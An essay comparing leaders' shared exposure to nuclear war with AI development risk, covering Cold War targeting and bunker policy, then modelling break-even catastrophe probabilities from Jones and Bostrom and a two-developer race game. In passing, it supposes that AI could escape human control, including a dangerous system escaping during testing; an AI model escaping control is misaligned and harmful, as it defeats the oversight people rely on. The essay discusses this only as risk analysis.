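American and Soviet leaders were within range of each other's nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, and American and Russian leaders still are. None of them has ordered a nuclear attack on the other side. This is the longest test so far of whether leaders take care to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them too. The result is hard to interpret because these leaders also built tens of thousands of warheads and may have come close to accidental war more than once.

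### Threatening the leaders themselves

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with more harm than the attack could be worth to him. He has to believe that some of his victim's weapons would survive and that somebody would give the order to fire them. President Jimmy Carter (1980), in *Presidential Directive/NSC-59*, wanted any adversary to recognize that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory".

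The harm also has to fall on something the attacker values, and Carter's advisers disagreed about what Soviet leaders valued. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, describes their debate in *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). At a meeting in April 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, agreed that the threat to the Soviet population deterred Soviet leaders most. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, disagreed, probably because he thought it more important to threaten the Soviet armed forces and leadership.

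PD-59, the directive Carter signed in July 1980, was closer to Brown's view. It included options for attacking the Soviet system of political control. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, the targets included important officials, the communications they used to govern and the shelters they would hide in. American planners wanted Soviet leaders to know that their shelters would not save them. They considered targeting the leadership a particularly harsh threat that raised fewer moral doubts than bombing cities.

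American guidance from 1974 had already counted political and military leaders among the targets. Ronald Reagan's administration continued to target leaders. The White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, which replaced PD-59 in 1981, ranked the Soviet leadership second, after nuclear forces.

When newspapers revealed PD-59 in August 1980, Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to end the war if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centres. Both administrations had thought of this and allowed a president to hold back the attack on the leadership, so that someone in Moscow would still have the power to stop fighting and a reason to do so.

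The threat may also have been unnecessary. PD-59's drafters believed that Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Studies since the Cold War suggest that those leaders knew neither side could win and had little confidence that their country would survive. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, warned at the time that threatening the leadership could only make Moscow feel more vulnerable.

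Threatening a dictator's life also may not make him do what his enemy wants. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, an online essay, describes how the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with destruction if it refused inspections, and to do so before the Soviets had their own bomb. One reader thought Stalin would have given in if the Americans had threatened to kill him, because he cared mainly about himself. Another replied that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors for years despite American threats to overthrow him. A ruler may think the threat is a bluff, or expect that giving in once will lead to further demands.

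### Bunkers for governments

Both sides also tried to protect their leaders. The Soviet Union built deep shelters in and around Moscow. Around 1960, the American government built a bunker for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, with beds for about 1,100 people. The bunker could not have withstood a direct hit, so it depended on secrecy. The journalist Ted Gup exposed it in the Washington Post in 1992. Tip O'Neill, a former speaker of the House, told Gup that he had lost interest in the bunker when he learned that his wife could not come.

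Carter signed PD-58, a directive on continuity of government, about a month before PD-59. Brzezinski (1980), in *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, presented the two directives to Carter as parts of one series. Brzezinski doubted that the existing system could survive a well-planned attack, pass authority to a third or fourth successor if necessary, and still retaliate in a coordinated way.

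A National Security Council paper from about the same time gave one reason for doubt. The locations of the main relocation sites were public, so the government had to assume that the Soviet Union would send as many weapons as it took to destroy them. The paper considered putting a president's successors in a submarine, but getting them aboard in time would be difficult, and their radio messages could give away its position. The cheapest option that seemed likely to work was to move each successor at random between buildings such as motels and schools.

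The president had even less chance. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered an attack that came while he was in Washington. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* quotes its finding that he could either command the forces until he died or try to escape, "but not both".

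In March 1982, the Reagan administration rehearsed a nuclear war with William Rogers, a former secretary of state, playing the president. On the fourth day, an imaginary Soviet strike killed the president in the White House. Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA playing the vice president, then ordered retaliation from an airborne command post. In a parallel exercise, officials took possible successors to secret locations. One of them, the health secretary Richard Schweiker, had trouble following the briefing on the war plan. A CIA official who took part found it daunting that about thirty people were supposed to manage a world war and what remained of the country.

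Dwight Eisenhower, who was president when much of this planning began, never thought that a bunker would make nuclear war bearable. Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints* reports that he asked his cabinet who would bury the dead and where they would find the tools. *Raven Rock*, Graff's history of the bunkers, reports him saying that after a nuclear war "you might as well go out and shoot everyone you see" and then yourself. A refuge reduces its owner's fear only if he expects life afterwards to be worth living.

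### Leaders who feel too safe or too frightened

American planners worried that Soviet shelters would make war more tempting to the people inside them. This is the usual objection to protecting leaders, but leaving them as exposed as possible is also dangerous, because a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war has a reason to fire before he is certain it has begun.

In 1982, Reagan's briefers planned to tell him that he would have about 25 minutes' warning of missiles from Soviet territory and only a few minutes' warning of missiles from submarines. The American warning system had produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980. PD-59 nevertheless included an option to launch missiles on warning of an attack, before any Soviet warhead had landed. Brown wanted this option, but members of Brzezinski's staff called it "operationally a very dangerous thing".

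Leaders can also prepare for the danger of sudden death by letting other people give the order. Eisenhower secretly authorized some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg says he found that the commander in the Pacific had passed this authority to his subordinates. A general on a remote island could then have started a nuclear war because bad weather had cut off his radio during a crisis.

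In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union began operating a system called Perimeter, which allowed a few officers in a deep bunker to order a launch if nuclear explosions had cut them off from the leadership. The system was frightening, but it also meant that an ageing general secretary did not have to decide within minutes, because killing him would no longer prevent retaliation.

Government bunkers can reduce the danger in the same way. If a successor will survive to retaliate, an enemy gains less by killing the president, and the president has less reason to rush a decision to launch. A billionaire's refuge gives the public no such benefit. But a government would need to protect only a few people who could still communicate, not all its members, to provide this benefit.

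Fear of death restrains a leader only while he thinks restraint will keep him alive. It can make him careful for years, but once he believes missiles are on their way, it may make him reckless or have no effect.

### Fisher's proposal

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and negotiator who had been a pilot in the Second World War, thought that presidents were too far removed from the deaths they might cause. *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* (Galchen, 2025) traces his best-known suggestion to a 1981 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. An officer follows the president everywhere with a case containing the codes needed to launch nuclear weapons. Fisher proposed putting the codes inside a volunteer's chest instead (Boing Boing, 2015). The volunteer would carry a butcher's knife, and the president would have to kill the volunteer with it before killing tens of millions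 of others.

When Fisher mentioned this to friends in the Pentagon, they were appalled. They said that killing someone would distort the president's judgement and that he "might never push the button", according to the transcription *Roger Fisher on Proxy Murder*.

Fisher's readers usually take the reply as proof of his point, since it implies that a president can order a massacre more easily if he does not have to look at anyone. But his friends' worry was also reasonable, because deterrence depends on the enemy believing that the president would retaliate. If Soviet leaders had concluded that no decent man could use the knife, they would have had less to fear from attacking and might have been more willing to do it.

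Fisher's proposal also relies on a motive other than self-preservation. Moving the codes from a briefcase to a volunteer's chest would not put the president in any more danger. Fisher wanted the president to feel the deaths of other people, perhaps because the prospect of his own death had not seemed to make the discussion of war plans less abstract.

### Reagan's change of course

Reagan is the best-known example of a leader whose dread of nuclear war may have changed his policy. In October 1983, he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan (1983) wrote in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war.

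On 18 November, two days before ABC broadcast the film, military leaders briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) called the briefing "a most sobering experience". He also wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), he was troubled to learn from an intelligence report that Moscow took the idea of an American first strike seriously.

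In January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about relations with the Soviet Union. He met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in Geneva in November 1985, and they jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the film, the briefing and the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that September had changed Reagan's own views. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, she rejected two other possible explanations: that Reagan softened his policy because 1984 was an election year, or that his more moderate advisers took control of it. The Hoover reviewer was sceptical and called the policy change "alleged".

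Some of the evidence fits her account poorly. Reagan had already disliked nuclear weapons for years, and had said in an April 1982 radio address that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In the diary entry describing the sobering briefing, he also called *The Day After* anti-nuclear propaganda and planned to use it to show "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". New American missiles arrived in West Germany within a week. The film and the briefing may have made him more eager to talk to Moscow, but he was still unwilling to hold back weapons.

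Reagan had no Soviet partner for a major agreement until Gorbachev took office in March 1985, as History News Network points out. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on weapons, which gave him a reason to negotiate that had little to do with fear of dying.

Little of this evidence concerns Reagan's fear for his own life. He had survived an assassination attempt in 1981, and his briefers told him that an enemy would probably attack the places where he was supposed to shelter. But in his diary, he wrote about the destruction of a Kansas town and about what the Soviets must be feeling. His aides also knew that he hated the thought of ordering a launch. His story is better evidence that leaders can feel horror at mass death than that their wish to survive makes them careful.

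### The build-up and the near misses

Their leaders' exposure did not stop either side from building weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, the year after Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration. The build-up happened partly because each government feared that a surprise attack would destroy its weapons before it could use them. Having more warheads on more kinds of launcher made that less likely.

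Exposure also did not stop leaders from accepting serious risks. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles. He later put the chance of war at "between one in three and even". He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to avoid a war and were more cautious than many of their advisers, but they did not fully control their own forces.

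On 27 October 1962, American destroyers were trying to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it until Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. On the same day, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, which led Kennedy to remark that there was always some son of a bitch who didn't get the word. Soviet fighters went up to intercept the plane, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles.

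The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* describes two more incidents, both in 1983. On 26 September, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and did not treat the warning as an attack. In November, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83, Soviet forces raised their alert level. When the American general Leonard Perroots learned of this, he chose not to raise the alert level of his own forces in response.

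Historians disagree about how dangerous the November incident was. The president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", and History News Network considers the board's report the strongest evidence of real danger. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) disputes this, arguing that the Soviet programme for detecting a surprise attack was nowhere near ready for use and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched the exercise calmly.

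Arkhipov and Petrov would have been in great danger in a nuclear war, so their caution is consistent with the modest claim that exposure gives people some motive to be careful. But Arkhipov's captain was in the same submarine, so exposure cannot explain why the captain wanted to fire and Arkhipov did not. Temperament, training and chance are better explanations, and Arkhipov could easily have been on another boat.

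### What survival proves

The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that deterrence has worked, although its defenders often argue that it must have. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one (0.99⁷⁷). At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 93 percent. Decades without nuclear war therefore only roughly double the odds that the annual risk was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent.

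There is also survivorship bias, the error of judging a gamble only by the people who survived it. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* makes this point in reply to a reader who thought American politicians were right to ignore von Neumann. If they had been wrong, there might have been nobody left to say so, and a winning lottery ticket does not show that buying it was wise. The reader accepted this but still thought von Neumann's plan was worse, because it would have required the United States to indefinitely threaten every country that might build a bomb.

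The bias is weaker for nuclear war than for human extinction. Even a war that caused worldwide famine would probably leave historians alive in Australia who could record that deterrence had failed. The absence of any such war is therefore some evidence in favour of deterrence. Researchers can also use near misses to estimate the danger, but only if they don't treat each one as proof that the safeguards work.

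### How far the comparison with AI goes

Shared exposure seems to have deterred leaders from using nuclear weapons more than from acquiring them. A leader who attacks a nuclear-armed rival can expect disaster and has little to gain, while one who builds a bomb may gain security and prestige without anybody dying. But if people lost control of a technology, building it and putting it to work could be enough to cause the catastrophe. The decision to acquire the bomb is therefore the better comparison, and it is the less hopeful part of the nuclear record.

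The potential gains from AI are also much larger than those from a warhead. A government can use a missile only to threaten people, but a company can sell AI to almost every business in the world. A leader loses little benefit by giving up a first strike, but may lose profits, medical discoveries and an advantage over rivals by giving up advanced AI.

The danger from AI is also harder to see than the danger from nuclear weapons. Leaders after 1945 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and later tests showed what bigger bombs could do. They argued about strategy but did not doubt that a nuclear warhead would destroy a city. Many well-informed people doubt that AI could escape human control at all, and there is no equivalent of a nuclear test in an empty desert that could settle the question.

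A loss of control would probably also be an accident, at least for the people in charge. Deterrence works by persuading leaders not to attack, so it doesn't protect against a disaster that nobody chooses. The incidents of 1962 and 1983 are more relevant here than Reagan and Gorbachev's declaration. They suggest that frightened leaders still need reliable warnings, time to think and subordinates who are willing to question a machine.

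### Arms control in late 2026

Leaders in Washington and Moscow are about as exposed as Reagan and Gorbachev were, but most of the agreements from that period and the years after it have lapsed. The United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. In January 2022, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and made repeated nuclear threats to discourage other countries from helping Ukraine.

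New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. China has never accepted a limit on its arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and expects to exceed 1,000 by 2030.

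## How a self-interested person weighs catastrophe against gain

Unlike a nuclear first strike, a technology that might make its owner very rich or let him live much longer offers him a gain to weigh against the risk of dying. People who would all die in the same disaster can therefore disagree about whether to risk it, even if each reasons correctly about his own interests.

### The break-even probability

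Let a person's life as it is have a value of 1 and his death in the disaster a value of 0. If the technology works, his life will have a value of k. When the chance of disaster is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p) × k to him on average, and refusing is worth 1. He therefore does better by going ahead whenever (1 − p) × k > 1, which rearranges to:

p < 1 − 1/k

The right-hand side is his break-even probability, the chance of disaster at which he is indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it. It rises quickly with k:

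| Value of life if the technology works (k) | Highest risk the person accepts |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% |
| 1.05 | 5% |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |

The number k measures how much better life would be, not how much richer the person would be. Someone with k = 2 would accept a coin toss between death and the better life, but few people would take that gamble to double their salary.

Consider a developer who expects to run the most important company in history if his AI system works, which would double the value of his life (k = 2). A member of the public expects better medicine and cheaper goods but might lose her job, so success would raise the value of her life by only 5 percent (k = 1.05). He accepts any risk up to 50 percent, and she refuses anything above about 5 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, going ahead raises the average value of his life from 1 to 1.4 and lowers hers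 from 1 to about 0.74. The disaster would kill both of them, but he has much more to gain. His self-interest therefore doesn't protect her when the risk is between 5 and 50 percent, because he would go ahead where she would refuse.

A refuge makes the developer willing to accept even more risk. If his present life is worth 1, success would make it worth k, and disaster would leave him with a life worth d instead of killing him, then his break-even probability, the highest chance of disaster he would accept, is (k − 1)/(k − d). If k = 2, a bunker that preserved half the value of his present life (d = 0.5) would raise it from 50 to 67 percent.

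### Why money should tempt the rich less

The developer may already be rich, and more money probably could not double the value of his life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how far extra consumption can justify a risk of extinction. He modelled a planner who chooses for a whole society, but his model also implies that rich people should be unusually careful.

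Jones measured the value of a year of life with a formula that economists often use:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here c is what a person consumes in a year, and γ (gamma) determines how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū + log c. Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption cannot make a year of life worth more than ū.

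Jones set ū using typical American figures. A year of life is worth around $250,000, about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average person consumes in a year.

In his first model, each year that society runs AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1 percent chance of death is an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so society should go ahead. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

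How long society should run the AI depends greatly on γ. If γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost at the start is 12 percent of consumption and society should never turn the AI on. Jones said he made up both annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

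Rich people should be cautious because they are already near the ceiling. With γ at 2, Jones's figures put the average American's year of life at 6 on a scale that stops at 7. Infinite consumption would therefore give this person a k of only 7/6, which makes the break-even probability of catastrophe 14 percent. Someone who consumes half as much is at 5 and would accept a risk of up to 29 percent. Someone who consumes a hundred times the average is at 6.99 and should refuse any risk above about 0.14 percent.

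Jones's formula suggests that the people who own AI companies have the least to gain from anything AI could buy them, which would be good news if it described them accurately. But many billionaires work hard to become richer still. Their γ may be lower than Jones's preferred values, or they may want things his formula leaves out, such as power, fame, beating a rival or being the person who built the first superintelligence.

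### Why longer life changes the answer

In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept in each case.

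| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, people would accept barely more risk of extinction for infinite consumption than for fast growth, but they would accept a risk of more than one in four to double their lifespan. Jones explained that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units". Both change how long people can expect to live, so the ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit how much they would risk for extra years.

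The prospect of a longer life therefore removes most of the caution that wealth should bring. By Jones's equation, a person so rich that more consumption would add nothing to his life should accept no risk for the sake of growth, but up to a 25 percent risk for a doubled lifespan. He would still be slightly more careful than the average American, but not nearly careful enough to reassure her if she expected little from the technology herself. Some rich people do want to live longer. Sam Altman, for example, invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which is trying to add ten healthy years to the human lifespan.

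### Age

The value of extra years also depends on how many a person has left. Someone with L years to live who would gain G more from a success can expect (1 − p) × (L + G) years if he goes ahead and L years if he refuses. His break-even probability is therefore:

G/(L + G)

If success would add 40 years of life, a man with 10 years left should accept up to an 80 percent risk of death, because he is risking 10 years for a chance at 50. A woman with 50 years left should accept only up to 44 percent. The same disaster would kill them both, but he would lose a fifth as many years as she would.

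This matters because some of the world's most powerful people are old. In October 2026, Xi Jinping is 73, Vladimir Putin is 74 and Donald Trump is 80. The heads of AI companies tend to be younger. Altman, at 41, might live another 40 years. If AI added 40 more, his break-even probability would be 50 percent. The world's median age is a little over 30, so most people have more years at stake than any of these men.

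The calculation depends on an old leader believing that the treatment would arrive in time and work on him. If he thinks AI will cure only diseases he doesn't have, his G is small and his age doesn't make him more willing to take the risk. The calculation also leaves out any concern he has for other people.

### Children, other people and future generations

Suppose the man with 10 years left has a granddaughter with 70 years left, and he cares about her years as much as his own. A success would give each of them another 40. Together they stand to gain 80 years and have 80 to lose, so his break-even probability of catastrophe falls from 80 to 50 percent.

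Concern for other people changes the developer's answer in the same way. If he gives nine ordinary people (k = 1.05) the same weight as himself (k = 2), the ten lives are together worth 10 now and 11.45 after a success, so he should refuse any risk above 13 percent, rather than 50 percent. But caring about someone who has more to gain makes a person accept more risk. The woman with 50 years left would accept a 44 percent risk for herself alone, and 57 percent if she cared equally about a father with 10 years left.

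A person who wants humanity to continue after his death has more to lose. If the old man values humanity's future as much as 200 extra years of his own life, and success would not improve that future, his break-even probability falls from 80 to 16 percent (40/250). If he thinks AI would protect future generations from other dangers or make their lives much better, his break-even probability rises again.

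Jones found something similar when he gave more weight to the future. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption but no gain in lifespan, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it would fall to zero if society did not discount the future. But with longer lives, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 percent. In that model, births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so success creates a much larger population. Jones's planner counts every extra life as a benefit. In a simpler example where lifespans double and the number of births stays fixed, he got a limit of 50 percent. People who care about the future but do not think a larger population is better in itself would reach a much lower figure.

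Selfishness often gives people reason to be less cautious. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A selfish leader counts only his own remaining years as a loss, and these may be few. This weakens the case of optimists who like that shared exposure could restrain leaders without requiring much goodness from them.

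### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make human extinction a serious academic subject, and his earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive now and concludes that they should often accept a high risk. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already noted that this perspective favours speed, since advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

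Bostrom thought developing superintelligence was more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery, but he will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hoped that superintelligence would cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became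 twice as good.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. The limit is about 44 percent with Bostrom's medium-case discount rate of 3 percent a year and no improvement in the quality of life.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect a long life. Bostrom noted that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although the simple formula implies they would be indifferent. To allow for this, he used estimates from health economics in which doubling a lifespan less than doubles its value. If his medium estimate applies to ordinary lifespans, the man with 10 years left and 40 to gain should accept a risk of up to 70 percent instead of 80, and the woman with 50 years left should accept up to 35 percent instead of 44.

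### Now or later

AI developers can usually delay a launch to do more safety work. A person who would accept a 50 percent risk of catastrophe if this were the only chance to launch might still refuse it today if waiting would make the launch much safer.

Bostrom's second model covers this choice. It assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and that people keep dying at the usual rate in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in risk is larger than a person's chance of dying before a launch that would have saved him. If m₀ is the death rate before the launch, m₁ the death rate after it and r the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to:

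(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, the average person with 40 years left should wait about nine years, until the risk is 19 percent. Another year would then lower the risk by just under two percentage points, which is about what the person would lose by waiting.

The same formula gives the old and the young similar answers about whether to launch, but very different answers about when. If a successful launch would give everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years, a man with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 99 percent rather than never launch, and a woman with 50 years left should accept up to 96 percent. But he should wait only about four months and launch at a 48 percent risk, while she should wait 11 years, until the risk is 15 percent. An elderly leader and a young citizen can therefore both want the technology and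 both be fully exposed to the disaster, yet disagree about whether to triple the risk to get it sooner.

Bostrom observed that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. These considerations conflict for a rich old man, because his comfort gives him more to lose each year but he has fewer years left. Bostrom also thought that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out across the population, because old people worry about their grandchildren while young people worry about their parents. This is less likely among the elite, since a leader in his seventies rarely has living parents and most of the people he loves are probably younger than he is.

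In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumed that safety research would progress fastest in the first months after a developer had built a very capable system, because researchers could then study the system itself. Under that assumption, it is often best to reach that stage quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. He summarized the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress and on the system being safe to study, since pausing would not be safe if a dangerous system could escape during testing.

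Jones left safety research out of his calculations but noted that it might be best to delay AI until the risk could fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, he reported that correcting an error in his code had made a pause the best choice in his model in some cases where it had not been before.

Besides waiting, people can pay to make the technology safer. Jones values the life of a typical 40-year-old American at about 10 million dollars, so a selfish person of that age should be willing to pay around 100,000 dollars to remove a 1 percent chance of dying. But one person's payment would barely change the total risk, so this willingness to pay is useful only if a government can collect the money from everyone. Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), list a follow-up paper on how much society should spend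 to reduce the risk from AI.

Bostrom warned that a badly designed pause could make things worse, for example by moving the work to secret military programmes or less careful countries. He also worried that a pause might never end, because each new group of leaders might be healthy and comfortable enough to put off the launch for another few decades. He expected competition to prevent this unless one organization controlled the technology, and he said that his models did not by themselves support any particular policy.

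### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticized Bostrom for leaving future generations out of the calculation. Bostrom had said he would leave that analysis for later work, but Häggström thought this wasn't enough, because readers might meanwhile use Bostrom's paper to justify a reckless launch. He also doubted that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the model, even for the chance to live to 1,000, and argued that nobody should take such risks without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

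The point about consent concerns who may act on Bostrom's arithmetic, not whether it is correct. A surgeon can explain the odds to a patient and let him decide, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for billions of people with different ages, hopes and attitudes to risk. A developer who accepts a 50 percent risk may be rational about his own life and still have no right to gamble with the life of someone who accepts only 5 percent.

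Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, and answered some objections there. One reader said that people care about their children's happiness and about the world not ending, neither of which appears in a count of healthy years. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for children, and that the end of the world belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize the risk of extinction. Another reader pointed out that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom thought that considering only people now alive might be one part of a more complete view, and was therefore worth examining by itself.

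Readers also objected that the paper omits outcomes worse than death. Bostrom compared ordinary life, a very long life and death, but powerful people might build an AI that obeys them and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the formula with d, if the bad outcome is as far below death as ordinary life is above it (d = −1), the limit falls from 50 to 33 percent for a person with k = 2, and from 5 to 2.4 percent for a person with k = 1.05.

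The people the AI obeyed would count this outcome as a success, so they would have no selfish reason to lower their limit. One defender of the paper thought a world with a single all-powerful ruler would probably be far better than the present one, because the ruler could make everyone rich and healthy while giving up almost nothing himself. Whether he did so would depend entirely on his character, and his subjects could not remove him if they had misjudged it.

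Another objection was that, under Bostrom's simple model, a launch would be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill almost 97 percent of people, provided the rest got 1,400 years each. This follows from a footnote in which he said that the chance of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch would kill. Bostrom replied that the model was meant only to show the effect on average life expectancy, not that such a risk was acceptable. In Jones's model, too, the death of a tenth of the population is equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction. This is reasonable for someone who has no idea whether he would be among the dead. But an elite that expects to survive would see little risk to itself in the death of a tenth of the population, and a real risk in a 10 percent chance of extinction.

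### A 95 percent chance of great power

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a state might gamble at odds of 95 to 5. The break-even formula suggests that this concedes a great deal, because a leader should accept a 5 percent risk if success would make his life just over 5 percent better (1/0.95 = 1.053). Many ambitious people would expect far more than that from becoming the most powerful person in history. The gamble could therefore be prudent from the leader's own point of view, though it would be reckless with other people's lives, since a 5 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 400 million deaths on average.

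Their reply, that the real odds are far worse than 5 percent, will sway selfish leaders only if it convinces them that the risk is very high. A leader with k = 2 will refuse only if he puts the risk above 50 percent, and one with k = 10 only if he puts it above 90. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the risk is close to certain, and that nobody can yet control a superintelligence well enough to benefit from it. A leader who agreed with them would refuse, whatever his age or ambition. But one who put the risk at 20 percent, which is frightening by ordinary standards, might still go ahead.

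The option to wait offers more hope of restraining a self-interested person. He might accept a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if he had to decide today, but prefer to wait five years if that would reduce the risk to 5 percent. He would go without the benefits for five years but have a better chance of living to enjoy them. Waiting suits him only if he expects to be alive and still in power by then, and does not expect a rival to build the technology first.

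## Why people who share a danger may still race

A developer who would prefer to wait until a technology is safer may build it now anyway, because he expects a rival to build it if he does not. Holding back would then leave him exposed to the same disaster, without his share of the gains.

### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to build a dangerous technology without knowing what the other will do. If neither builds, both keep their present lives, which each values at 1. If either builds, the probability that everyone dies and gets 0 is p, whether one or both build. If the technology works, a sole builder gets 2 and the other, who has fallen behind, gets 0.5, while two builders share the gains and get 1.25 each.

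The table gives each developer's average result for three values of p.

| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | Sole builder | Rival of a sole builder | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 1.125 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the rival builds, a developer gets 1.25 × (1 − p) by building and 0.5 × (1 − p) by abstaining. Since he faces the danger either way, he should build unless death is certain. If the rival abstains, he gets 2 × (1 − p) by building and 1 by abstaining, so he should build only if p is below 50 percent, his break-even probability. Both developers would rather both build than both abstain when 1.25 × (1 − p) is more than 1, that is, when p is below 20 percent.

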